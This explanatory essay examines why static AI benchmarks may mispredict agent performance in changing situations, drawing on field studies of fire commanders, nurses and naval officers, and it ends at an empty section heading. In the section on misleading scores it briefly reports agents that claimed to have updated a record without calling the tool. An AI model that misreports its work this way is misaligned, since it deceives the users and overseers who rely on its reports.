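# Why static question-answering benchmarks may mispredict AI performance in dynamic real-world decisions

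## What static benchmarks measure and what changing situations demand

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare models. Many of the best-known are static question-answering benchmarks, such as MMLU, which spans academic and professional subjects. Each question is complete, and the model is scored on a single answer that affects nothing afterwards.

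Some of the work that people might give AI models differs from a static benchmark because the situation changes during the decision and in response to it. A fire spreads while the commander is still deciding, and the commander's orders then affect how it spreads. A battle or a deteriorating patient also changes in both ways. Psychologists have long argued over how far tidy laboratory tasks predict what people do in such situations, and the same question now applies to benchmarks for AI models.

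### How a static benchmark works

Here is an invented item of the usual kind:

> A fire now needs two crews to put it out, and that number doubles every three minutes. You have five crews at the scene. What should you do? (A) Send two crews and hold three in reserve. (B) Attack with all five crews. (C) Withdraw and protect the neighbouring buildings. (D) Wait for a fuller report.

The answer key gives B, because two crews would leave no margin. A program sends the text to the model, compares the model's answer with the key, and moves on to the next item. The benchmark score is the percentage of items the model answers correctly.

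No item in a static benchmark depends on the answer to an earlier one, so a tester can run thousands of them in any order, or all at once, and run them again next year on a new model. Models from different companies can be tested on exactly the same wording. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) acknowledges that static benchmarks are standardised, repeatable and easy to compare, even though he works for a company that makes a rival kind of evaluation tool. Static benchmarks also tend to take less effort. When the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) noted in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this took more effort than most standard benchmarks, which often keep to tasks that are easy to grade.

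This is convenient, but the writer of the item has already done much of the commander's job by finding the fire, counting the crews, estimating the growth rate, recognising that a decision is due and narrowing the possibilities to four.

### Tasks that change while someone decides

A dynamic decision task requires a series of decisions in a situation that changes both on its own and because of what the decision-maker does. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder use a 1991 definition which adds that the decisions depend on one another and must be made in real time.

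Their own example is a simulated forest fire on a map of 324 squares. The participant plays the fire chief and commands eight units, each of which crosses one square per time step while the fire keeps spreading. A chief who sends only as many units as a distant fire needs at the moment of the order will have too few when they arrive. In their first experiment, ten students gave an average of 15 commands before any fire had started, enough to move nearly all eight units towards places where a fire might break out. An exam item doesn't allow this kind of response, because the test-taker can act only after the question is posed. Distant fires still burned 5.7 squares on average, whereas correct orders from the starting positions would have limited the loss to four.

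An AI model that takes on such a task works as an agent, meaning it takes many steps toward a goal, usually through software tools. A user can doubt or ignore a false statement in a chat window, but Bousetouane points out that an agent's false belief can trigger a wrong tool call or distort decisions several steps later.

### What real settings contain

An early account of what laboratory tasks leave out came from research on naturalistic decision making, which studies how experienced people decide in real settings with time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly argued in the opening chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993, edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues) that researchers had concentrated on the "decision event", in which one person surveys a known and fixed set of options, weighs the consequences and picks one. Answering a multiple-choice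 question is a similar task.

They contrast it with a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander sees no smoke from the front. He walks round the side and sees through a basement window that the laundry chute is burning, so he sends his crew to the first and second floors with hoses. They report that the fire is already above them. When he returns to the front, smoke is pouring from the eaves. He calls for a second unit and switches his whole crew from fighting the fire to searching the rooms. Everyone gets out, but the fire guts the building.

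Orasanu and Connolly drew eight features from cases like this. The problem is ill-structured because the commander has to work out what he is facing, no single procedure is accepted, and several solutions may be equally good. Information is uncertain and goes out of date, since a fire that was small five minutes ago may be large now. In business or war, an opponent may also plant false information. Goals shift and compete, as when the commander stops trying to save the building in order to save the people in it.

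Decisions outside the laboratory also involve feedback loops. People usually take a series of actions rather than make one decisive choice, and they act partly to deal with the problem and partly to learn about it. A physician may prescribe a drug as both a treatment and a test, because a patient who improves on it probably had the infection it cures. Feedback can make real decisions easier than exam questions, since an early mistake may produce the information needed to correct it. But real decisions can also be harder when the link between actions and effects is so loose that nobody can tell which action caused what.

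Time pressure rules out long comparisons of options. Fire commanders mostly recognise the type of fire, think of one workable action and imagine carrying it out to check that it would work. The psychologist Gary Klein named this recognition-primed decision making. Stakes are high, several people have to maintain a shared understanding of the situation, and their organisation imposes its own goals and rules. Orasanu and Connolly did not mean the eight features as a strict definition, and they doubted that any one setting would show all of them at their worst.

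A written question can describe most of these, such as a conflicting goal, an unreliable report, a standing order or a colleague who disagrees, and a model's answer will show whether it can reason about them. A static item cannot contain feedback on the model's own actions, or time that passes while the model works. Ill-structured problems are a borderline case, because writing a question with one right answer already imposes a structure. The two kinds of task therefore do differ, but by less than the full list of eight suggests.

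### The same fire with a clock

Suppose the fire in the exam item goes out when at least as many crews as it needs attack it together, and that a smaller force does nothing to slow its growth. After t minutes the fire needs 2 × 2^(t/3) crews. That comes to two at the start, four after three minutes and eight after six. Five crews are enough as long as

2 × 2^(t/3) ≤ 5, which gives t ≤ 3 × log₂(2.5) ≈ 3.97 minutes.

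The order "attack with all crews" therefore works if the commander gives it within about four minutes. At five minutes, the fire needs more than six crews, so the order fails. If the crews need two minutes to get into position, the deadline drops to just under two minutes. On the written test, answer B earns full marks no matter how long it takes to give.

An agent can also fail the exam but handle the real fire well. An agent that begins with answer A, sees after a minute that the fire is growing, and immediately sends the other three crews will put the fire out, but it scores zero on the exam. An agent that deliberates for five minutes and then chooses B is marked correct, even though it would lose the building.

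### Three ways a score can mislead

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a later outcome that people care about. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and interviews, and felt sure he could predict how each would do. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that results from the officer school showed his assessments had negligible validity. The candidates had gone through exercises in the field rather than a paper exam, so even a test that looks realistic can predict almost nothing.

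Construct validity is a separate matter and concerns how far a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The fire item might appear in a test of "emergency command" but in practice measure reading and arithmetic. A current example is the "time horizon" that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses to express their ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Human time therefore tracks difficulty for AI, but unevenly, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

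To compare two tests, researchers often use rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely the tests agree on the order of the models. Take five invented models:

| Model | Static score | Rank | Success in a changing task | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 1 | 41% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 88% | 2 | 44% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 85% | 3 | 30% | 4 | 1 |
| D | 79% | 4 | 33% | 3 | 1 |
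| E | 70% | 5 | 12% | 5 | 0 |

With n models, the usual formula (Spearman's) is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). Here that gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which most people would call strong agreement. But with only five models, eight of the 120 possible orderings would agree at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a result about one time in fifteen.

Even at 0.8, ranking models by their static scores can put them in the wrong order. A buyer who picks the top scorer gets A, even though B is better at the job. In practice, differences between the top models are often small and depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's overall benchmark index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, while Fable leads on software engineering by 167 to 164.

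The *level* of success is another thing to get wrong, and rank correlation is blind to it. Halve every success rate in the right-hand half of the table and the correlation is still 0.8. A simple calculation shows how the order can survive while the level collapses. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, each of which must go right, with no chance of repair. A model that gets 95% of single steps right will finish about 36% of such tasks, and one that gets 98% right will finish about 67%. The better model is still better, but neither is anywhere near its single-step score. (Chances to notice and fix errors push the figures back up.)

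Epoch AI found a shortfall of this sort when it tested models on its own work. The best models in October 2026 met 65% of the requirements that Hong and colleagues would apply to an employee, and a reviewer would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the group's benchmark index. Charts and research plans do not change on their own while someone works on them, so these results show a gap between benchmarks and open-ended work, but not how much a changing situation would widen it.

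Finally, a score may not show what kind of failure to expect. In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which an event upsets the plan halfway through, such as a change in ticket prices while the agent is buying the cheapest flight. One recurring error was to carry on as if the old state still held. A static test cannot reveal this error because its state never changes. Bousetouane found agents that reported updating a record without calling the tool that does so. Anyone grading only the final message would have passed them. Two models with the same success rate may need different safeguards if one acts on stale information and the other skips required checks.

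### Why static scores might predict well anyway

Acting well draws on the same knowledge and reasoning as answering written questions correctly. A model that does not understand that fires grow, for example, will do badly both on an exam about firefighting and in managing a fire. If one general ability drives both kinds of task, models that do better on written tests will also do better in real situations, even if the tests leave out much of what those situations involve. Researchers have looked for such an ability by correlating scores across tests. If it exists, it would also help testers predict how well a model will perform. They could run a few models on both kinds of task, fit a curve from one score to the other, and use it to forecast the next model's results.

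A test in a changing situation is useful only if it improves on the forecast from a model's static scores. Otherwise, the cheaper static test is better. Static scores seem most likely to fall short in two cases. The leading models have similar static scores, so even a strong correlation across all models gives little help in choosing among the best three. Developers also sometimes train a model towards a particular benchmark, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the SAT. This can raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure.

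### How capable agents are in late 2026

Evidence of failure in this field goes out of date within months. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's middle forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

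AI performance on work that calls for judgment lags behind its performance on work that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet within a year the models' performance on such tasks had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

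Long time horizons on software tasks are good evidence that agents can sustain long chains of action. They are weaker evidence about how agents would handle fires, because a codebase, unlike a fire, mostly stays as the agent left it. The errors that Hui and colleagues recorded show what can go wrong when a situation changes. But the strongest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released several stronger ones, so only a new test can show how often the newest agents still make these errors.

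## Field studies of how experts decide in firefighting, nursing and command

Knowing what competent commanders do at a fire helps in judging whether a written test can predict performance there. In 1985 the US Army paid for a study of fire commanders, hoping to design better decision aids for its own command staff. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) recount in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that they expected commanders to be too rushed to weigh many options and to compare only two, which seemed to them a radical hypothesis. For most decisions, however, the commanders reported considering only one option.

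### The fireground study

The researchers interviewed 26 officers who had at least 12 years in the fire service and averaged 23. The interviews concentrated on incidents that were unusual or had tested the officer as a commander. The 32 incidents were 29 fires, two rescues and one gas leak.

Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and searched it for decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. They found 156 across all the interviews. For each one, they tried to establish what the officer had seen and known, which other actions the officer had considered, and how long the choice had taken.

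At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew from experience what to do. Officers compared options at 18 points, or just under 12%. (The 18 comes from the researchers' tables; their discussion gives 16.) Even these comparisons were simple. One commander needed to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose a hand ladder over what remained of the staircase because the ladder was safer. Most decisions took less than a minute, counting only the time spent choosing an action. The researchers later regretted leaving out the time officers spent working out what was going on, which they came to see as often the most important part.

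In one incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the seat of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than he expected. He backed off and tried again, then noticed that the house was becoming intensely hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving. The main fire had been in the basement, which explained why the water had done so little and why the house was both hot and quiet. The officer credited a "sixth sense". The researchers suggest that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit together in the way his experience had taught him to expect.

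They counted this case among the 127, along with two others in which a mismatch prompted the decision. That is a broad use of "recognition", since the officer noticed that the fire was not behaving like any he knew.

The clearest exception to the general pattern was a fire at an oil and gas pumping station. In midwinter a storage tank ruptured and the oil ignited, sending up flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none had ever faced anything like it. The site had no water and very little foam, and other tanks looked ready to explode. Most of the firefighters wore masks against the cold, so it was hard to tell who was in charge. They argued for two days about what to do and achieved little, then spent the third day planning. The commander said of the period before outside consultants arrived that "our heads were like stone". The fire took a week to contain.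 The researchers credit the eventual success largely to the consultants, who had dealt with fires of this size and saw immediately what the situation required.

Separating this fire from the others makes the pattern easier to see:

| How the officer reached the decision | All other incidents | Pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type | 114 | 10 |
| Matched it to one remembered incident | 3 | 0 |
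| Compared two or more options | 10 | 8 |
| Devised a new option | 7 | 4 |
| Total decision points | 134 | 22 |

Officers relied on a match at 45% of decision points at the pumping station, compared with 87% elsewhere. This fits the idea that people fall back on comparing options when they lack experience. But the officers at the pumping station also had more time and were deciding in groups, and people who have to agree on a plan naturally suggest alternatives to one another. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference was due to inexperience.

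### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews, and he described it more fully in a chapter of his 1993 book with colleagues. In the model, a commander first recognizes the type of situation and so knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and how people usually respond.

The apartment fire described earlier shows all four. At first the commander thought the fire was just starting in a vertical shaft, so his goal was to put it out before it spread. The important cue was how far up the shaft it had climbed. He expected his crews to get above it in time, and the usual action was to attack it from there with hoses.

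In the simplest cases the commander acts immediately. If there is time, he first imagines carrying out the action at that particular scene and looks for anything that might go wrong. One rescue officer found an unconscious driver trapped in a crashed car whose doors would not open. The standard procedure was to pry the metal apart with a hydraulic tool, but he noticed that the roof supports had snapped and thought his crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds picturing how they would turn the driver and support his back, and ran through it at least once more. Then he gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

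A commander imagines carrying out an action and adjusts it if it almost works. If it cannot work, he drops it and tries the next most typical one. In one incident, a semi-conscious woman had jumped from an overpass and was dangling from the supports of a highway sign while two firefighters held on to her. The officer in charge first thought of the usual rescue harness, but it fastened from the front and she was hanging face down. A second standard device had the same problem. He looked for another way to use it but found nothing simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He considered four possibilities in under a minute and never compared them with each other.

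This procedure stops at the first action that seems good enough, so it may miss a better one. But the commander always has something ready to do if they suddenly have to act, whereas someone who scores every option on every criterion has no answer until they finish the analysis.

In the last part of the model, when events do not unfold as expected, the commander reconsiders both what kind of situation this is and what to do. When smoke appeared at the eaves of the apartment building, the commander pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke along the corridor. He began treating it as a fire in the whole building instead of a shaft fire. His goal was now rescue, and the front stairway, which had hardly mattered before, became the main way out.

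The idea that skill rests on recognition comes partly from research on chess. Kahneman and Klein describe early studies in which grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider the best ones. Later researchers estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to acquire. *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* (Klein, 2015) likewise defines intuition as the use of patterns learned from experience. Klein adds that experienced people need help making sense of events but seldom need help choosing between options.

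In the 1990s the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant features of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A person can succeed at one level and fail at another. The officer in the house with the basement fire noticed the heat and the quiet but did not understand them. He still anticipated danger well enough to leave, so people do not always need to succeed at one level before reaching the next.

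In the 2000s, Klein and his colleagues developed the data/frame theory of sensemaking. A frame is a story, map or other structure that a person uses to explain the data. People's current frame guides what they notice, and what they notice may lead them to change the frame. When a fact doesn't fit, they can explain it away, extend the frame to include it, compare the frame with a rival, or look for a new one. Explaining such facts away is often sensible, because many turn out to be unimportant, but it also lets people hold on to a mistaken explanation for too long.

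A fire at a plastics factory illustrates the process. The commander saw smoke at the front, took it for a simple fire and trained hoses on the source. If the water had been reaching the seat of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It did not, so he began to suspect that the fire was deeper inside. Then a crew on the roof reported that the roof felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to an inexperienced person, so he climbed up to check. He found that they were right and ordered everyone off. He now believed that a larger fire was burning directly underneath.

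### Later studies of commanders, nurses and naval officers

Klein's 1993 chapter brings together five studies in which researchers counted how often people relied on recognition for non-routine decisions. The first row is the study described above.

| People studied | Decision points | Handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fire commanders | 156 | 80% |
| Urban fire commanders, follow-up: experts | 48 | 58% |
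| Urban fire commanders, follow-up: novices | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire command teams | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The follow-up compared expert and novice fire commanders. Some of the drop from 80% to 58% comes from a change in what the researchers counted. The first study included every decision in an incident, even trivial ones, whereas the second included only non-routine command decisions. Experts relied on recognition in about 28 of 48 decisions, and novices in about 15 of 33. This gap is in the direction the model predicts, but it is weak evidence. If experts and novices relied on recognition equally often, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in four. The true uncertainty is greater because several decisions came from the same person.

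The shares for recognition may be too low, because the coders recorded a comparison whenever there was any sign that someone had contrasted two options, even if the person soon stopped. Still, people in several of these groups compared options about as often as they relied on recognition. The wildfire teams used recognition for 56% of decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of organisational ones, such as whether to relieve someone of command. Klein concluded that people tend to compare options when the information is abstract or numerical, when different groups disagree, or when they will have to justify the choice. Time pressure encourages recognition but is not necessary for it. The design engineers had no time pressure and relied on recognition for 60% of their decisions.

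Kahneman and Klein describe research by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter on nurses in newborn intensive care. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. By asking about specific babies, the researchers drew up a list of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training programme. Because a blood test can later confirm the infection, these judgments are easier to check than a fire commander's.

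Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used similar interviews to study necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed between 20% and 40% of the babies who developed it. Early signs include a swelling abdomen and traces of blood in the stool. Babies in intensive care often show one of these for harmless reasons, so a single sign reveals little. The nurses instead watched how signs accumulated:

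- One or two early signs in the gut raised mild concern. The nurse began to look for more of them, and for signs of infection such as a change in colour or more frequent pauses in breathing.
- Two or more gut signs together with signs of infection usually led the nurse to alert a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that staff could stop feeding and examine the baby.
- A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant that the baby needed immediate attention.

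The textbooks Militello consulted often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. A student could memorise the list and still not know which signs should cause alarm, or what to look for after noticing the first.

But Militello found few differences in strategy between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five with less experience. She suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn this skill. With only five nurses in the second group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

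Naval command became a major subject of this research after 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner and the US Navy started a programme on decision making under stress. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, studied officers who defend the same type of ship against air attack, to identify the decisions they make, the strategies they use and the cues they depend on. When commanding officers and tactical action officers assessed a situation, 87% of the information exchanges involved matching its features to earlier experience. In another 12%, the officers built a new story to explain what they were seeing. Story building is closer to the data/frame account than to simple recognition, and it matters most in unfamiliar cases.

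### How far to trust the interviews

Most of this evidence depends on what people remembered about their own thinking. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect decision makers to explain accurately why they decided as they did, and the nurses who could not describe their own judgments are an example. Memory is also a problem because 13 of the 32 fireground incidents had happened more than a year before the interview.

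The fireground researchers asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at particular moments, and avoided asking why they had acted. They first probed for evidence that the officer had compared options, and accepted other accounts only when they found none. Because the officers kept insisting that they had not compared anything, the interviewers probably did not lead them to that answer. However, the interviews cannot rule out comparisons too quick or automatic for the officers to notice.

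Klein replies that nobody can prove that something did not happen, so those who believe in hidden comparisons should provide the evidence. This argument is weak, because both sides are making claims about mental processes that no one has observed. His better argument is that a person probably cannot carry out a systematic analysis in less than a minute. That rules out scoring every option on every criterion, but a person could still briefly compare two options.

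Recording people's thoughts as they work reduces the dependence on memory. Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes did this in *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, with professional firefighters who took the role of commander. The drawback is that nobody is in danger in a simulation.

The figure of 127 out of 156 decision points also depends on how hard the interviewers looked for alternatives. The officers usually could not name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. They counted a decision whenever they could identify two possible actions. This adds cases in which the officer considered only one option, because an officer cannot have compared alternatives that never came to mind. The finding that officers seldom recalled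 comparing options is more reliable than any exact percentage.

Someone also had to sort the decisions into categories. For the fireground study, colleagues read and criticised each other's analyses, but they made no formal measurement of how often two coders would agree. A later check of the group's methods found agreement of between 87% and 94%. Some agreement happens by luck, and a common measure called kappa corrects for this:

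kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If coders choose between two equally common categories, they will agree half the time by guessing. Correcting for this, 87% agreement gives a kappa of (0.87 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.74, and 94% gives 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. Militello did report kappa for the nursing study. Her coders agreed much more about the cues nurses mentioned (0.81) and how worried the nurses were (0.82) than about what the nurses did (0.50).

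A more serious limitation is that the fireground researchers studied how officers decided without scoring whether the decisions were right, though they mention finding some errors of judgment. In the overpass rescue, the officer's choice of a ladder belt failed. Ladder belts fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman was slender and limp, so she slipped through and fell. She survived because a ladder crew happened to be below to catch her. The officer realised afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists. Comparing more options might have helped, but only if he had thought of the rope.

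In a worse case from Klein's chapter, an Israeli general had to decide what to do about an aircraft that had appeared to prepare for landing and then fled west. He tried to imagine why an innocent pilot would do this, could not think of a plausible reason, and concluded that the flight was not legitimate. Israeli fighters brought down the aircraft, which was a Libyan passenger jet that had lost its way, and more than a hundred people died. Klein presents this as an example of recognition and mental simulation, and argues that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better strategy. Klein's model describes the general's reasoning well even though his conclusion was wrong, so a good description of how experts think does not guarantee that they are right.

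The way these studies chose their experts does not establish that the experts decided well. Militello's experts were nurses with at least five years in intensive care whose managers had nominated them. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, caution that rank and years of experience are not always good guides to performance. Chess provides firmer evidence that recognition can work well, because it has objective results and strong players do find better moves. That evidence may not apply to fires and hospital wards, because experience produces reliable intuition only where cues are dependable and people learn from the results.

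Klein and his co-authors described their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not firm evidence for the model. The claim that experts rarely compare options is most open to these objections. The findings about cues are stronger because researchers can check a cue against a blood test result or whether a floor collapsed. They are also the most relevant to written tests.

### What a written question leaves out

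An examiner could turn the basement fire into a question: "You are inside a burning house. Water is having little effect, the heat is increasing and it has become strangely quiet. What should you do?" Many people with no training would answer that they should get out. The question is easy because the examiner has already picked three facts out of everything the officer could see, hear and feel, and put them side by side. At the real fire, most of the officer's achievement was noticing that those facts belonged together.

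Even a question that lists only accurate facts leaves part of the skill untested, because experts differ in what they look for. Klein discusses a study in which experienced burglars and police officers judged which homes were worth burgling. Both groups used the same simple rule, but the burglars relied on whether there was an alarm, and the police on how easily someone could get in through the ground floor. A question that mentions the alarm doesn't test whether someone would think to look for one. Similarly, a question that describes a roof as "spongy" removes the need to tell a dangerous roof from one that merely feels soft to a beginner.

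A test-taker also learns from a written question that there is a problem, and often what kind. Someone who reads about a newborn with a swollen abdomen, blood in the stool and poor colour knows to look for a diagnosis. On the ward, a nurse sees the swelling first, perhaps hours before the other signs, in a baby who may be well. She has to become suspicious enough to check the chart for an innocent explanation and to keep watching. She also has no list of possible actions to choose from. A test that provides one encourages the test-taker to compare options, which the fire commanders reported doing least.

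Better writing can restore some of what static tests leave out. Klein has trained soldiers with short paper scenarios that describe a mission and then introduce an unexpected twist that requires a quick decision. In another of his exercises, trainees write down what they would do and why, then compare their reasons with experts'. He noticed that the most effective scenarios came from people with field experience, who knew what the terrain and equipment made possible. A static test could borrow from these exercises by burying important cues among irrelevant ones or by asking what the test-taker would check next.

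A static question-answering benchmark fixes the moment of decision, whereas fire commanders have to judge when to act. They are supposed to inspect the whole scene first, but that can take too long. At one factory, a commander walking round the building saw fire burning through a wall. He stopped his inspection and immediately ordered hoses onto it, judging that he had found a good place to attack. At a restaurant fire, another commander went down to a lower basement to find the fire before sending for hoses. He then had to climb several flights of stairs, collect the crew and lead them back while the fire kept burning.

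Firefighters usually smother chemical fires with foam, but in a fire at a chemical plant, nearby storage tanks were at risk of exploding, and water would cool them better. Using both at once would have diluted the foam and made it useless. The commander cooled the tanks with water, watched the steam and heat waves coming off them until he judged that an explosion was no longer likely, and then switched to foam. On a written test, "water first, then foam" would be a complete answer, but the commander also had to know when the tanks were cool enough to switch.

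## When expert judgment fails: unpredictable settings, poor feedback and delay

Klein looked for ways to promote expert intuition, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. They worked together for several years on the question of when to trust expert intuition. They expected to disagree about many things but found that they agreed about most of them.

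Kahneman and Klein concluded that people develop skilled intuition only in high-validity environments, where observable cues reliably indicate what will happen next. People also need enough practice there, with quick and clear feedback, to learn the cues.

Firefighting and medicine meet the first condition fairly well, since a building that is about to collapse probably gives some sign of it. Share prices don't meet it, because traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict a rise. Long-term political forecasting is about as bad. When Philip Tetlock studied such forecasts, highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast. An environment can still have high validity when outcomes are uncertain. They count poker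 and warfare as high-validity environments because better choices improve the odds, even though many good choices fail.

The second condition, a chance to learn, can fail even when the setting is predictable. A skyscraper fire follows the same physics as any other fire, but firefighters have had no chance to learn how one behaves after unexpected damage to the heat shielding around the building's supports.

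People cannot tell from their confidence whether these conditions hold. Confidence depends largely on whether the information fits together, so weak but repetitive evidence can make someone very sure. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that people who say they are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters do much better. In one study, when they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They forecast every day and find out within 24 hours whether they were right, which suggests that good feedback can make people's confidence more accurate, as well as their judgment.

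### Clinicians against simple formulas

Kahneman's doubts about experts go back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. They forecast outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. The results of a 2000 review of 136 studies were less one-sided. Formulas did better in 63 and clinicians in eight, with no difference in the other 65.

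In 1970, Lewis Goldberg found that a formula built only from a clinician's own judgments was almost always more accurate than the clinician. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients whom other people had already diagnosed independently. For each clinician, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 test scales that best reproduced that clinician's judgments, then tested both the clinician and the resulting formula on new cases.

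Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that people are inconsistent and may judge the same case differently on another day. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose a clinician's underlying rule has a correlation of 0.5 with the true diagnosis, where 1 would be perfect. The clinician's judgments have a correlation of 0.8 with the rule, because mood and attention vary. If that variation is random, the judgments will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the diagnosis. A formula that applies the same rule every time keeps the full 0.5.

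These results give little support for replacing a fire commander with a formula. Building a formula requires a body of similar past cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that will not soon change. Kahneman and Klein also point out that the studies contain no clear example of clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula found. Formulas have the greatest advantage over people where cues are weak and consistency matters. They also outperform people in very predictable settings, such as running an airport's automatic trains, where people fail because their attention lapses.

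### Changing material, misleading feedback and uneven skill

Researchers reached opposite conclusions about experts partly because they studied different occupations. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, observed that decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, while cognitive psychologists had concentrated on static fields such as physics. His review found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, accountants and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. He linked good performance to several features, including material that stays the same.

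This seems to be direct evidence against expertise in dynamic decision tasks, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of change, because most people on the second list also try to predict human behaviour and seldom get good feedback. Test pilots appear on the first list, and weather forecasters do well even though the weather constantly changes. Change by itself therefore does not prevent expertise. It does more harm when it weakens the link between cue and outcome, or when the outcome arrives too late for people to learn from it.

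People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings where this happens "wicked", and gave the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling each patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

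Larrick and Feiler call a setting "wicked" when feedback is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. Emergency physicians see what happens to a patient in the first hours but often not the long-term result, and the patients who come back are not a representative sample of those they treated. A manager learns how the people they hired turned out, but not how the rejected candidates would have done. A shopkeeper who sells out knows that demand exceeded the stock, but not by how much. Feiler and two colleagues found that not seeing this excess demand leads people to underestimate demand, even when they have training and money at stake.

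A professional can be an expert in one part of the job and not in another. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think such unevenness is typical, and that it causes overconfidence because neither professionals nor observers can easily tell where the skill ends.

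Skill can also depend on how information is presented. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which physicians diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, a written list of everything visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, apparently because it disrupted their usual way of looking. A written exam based on such lists would understate the gap between trainees and experts.

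### The beer distribution game

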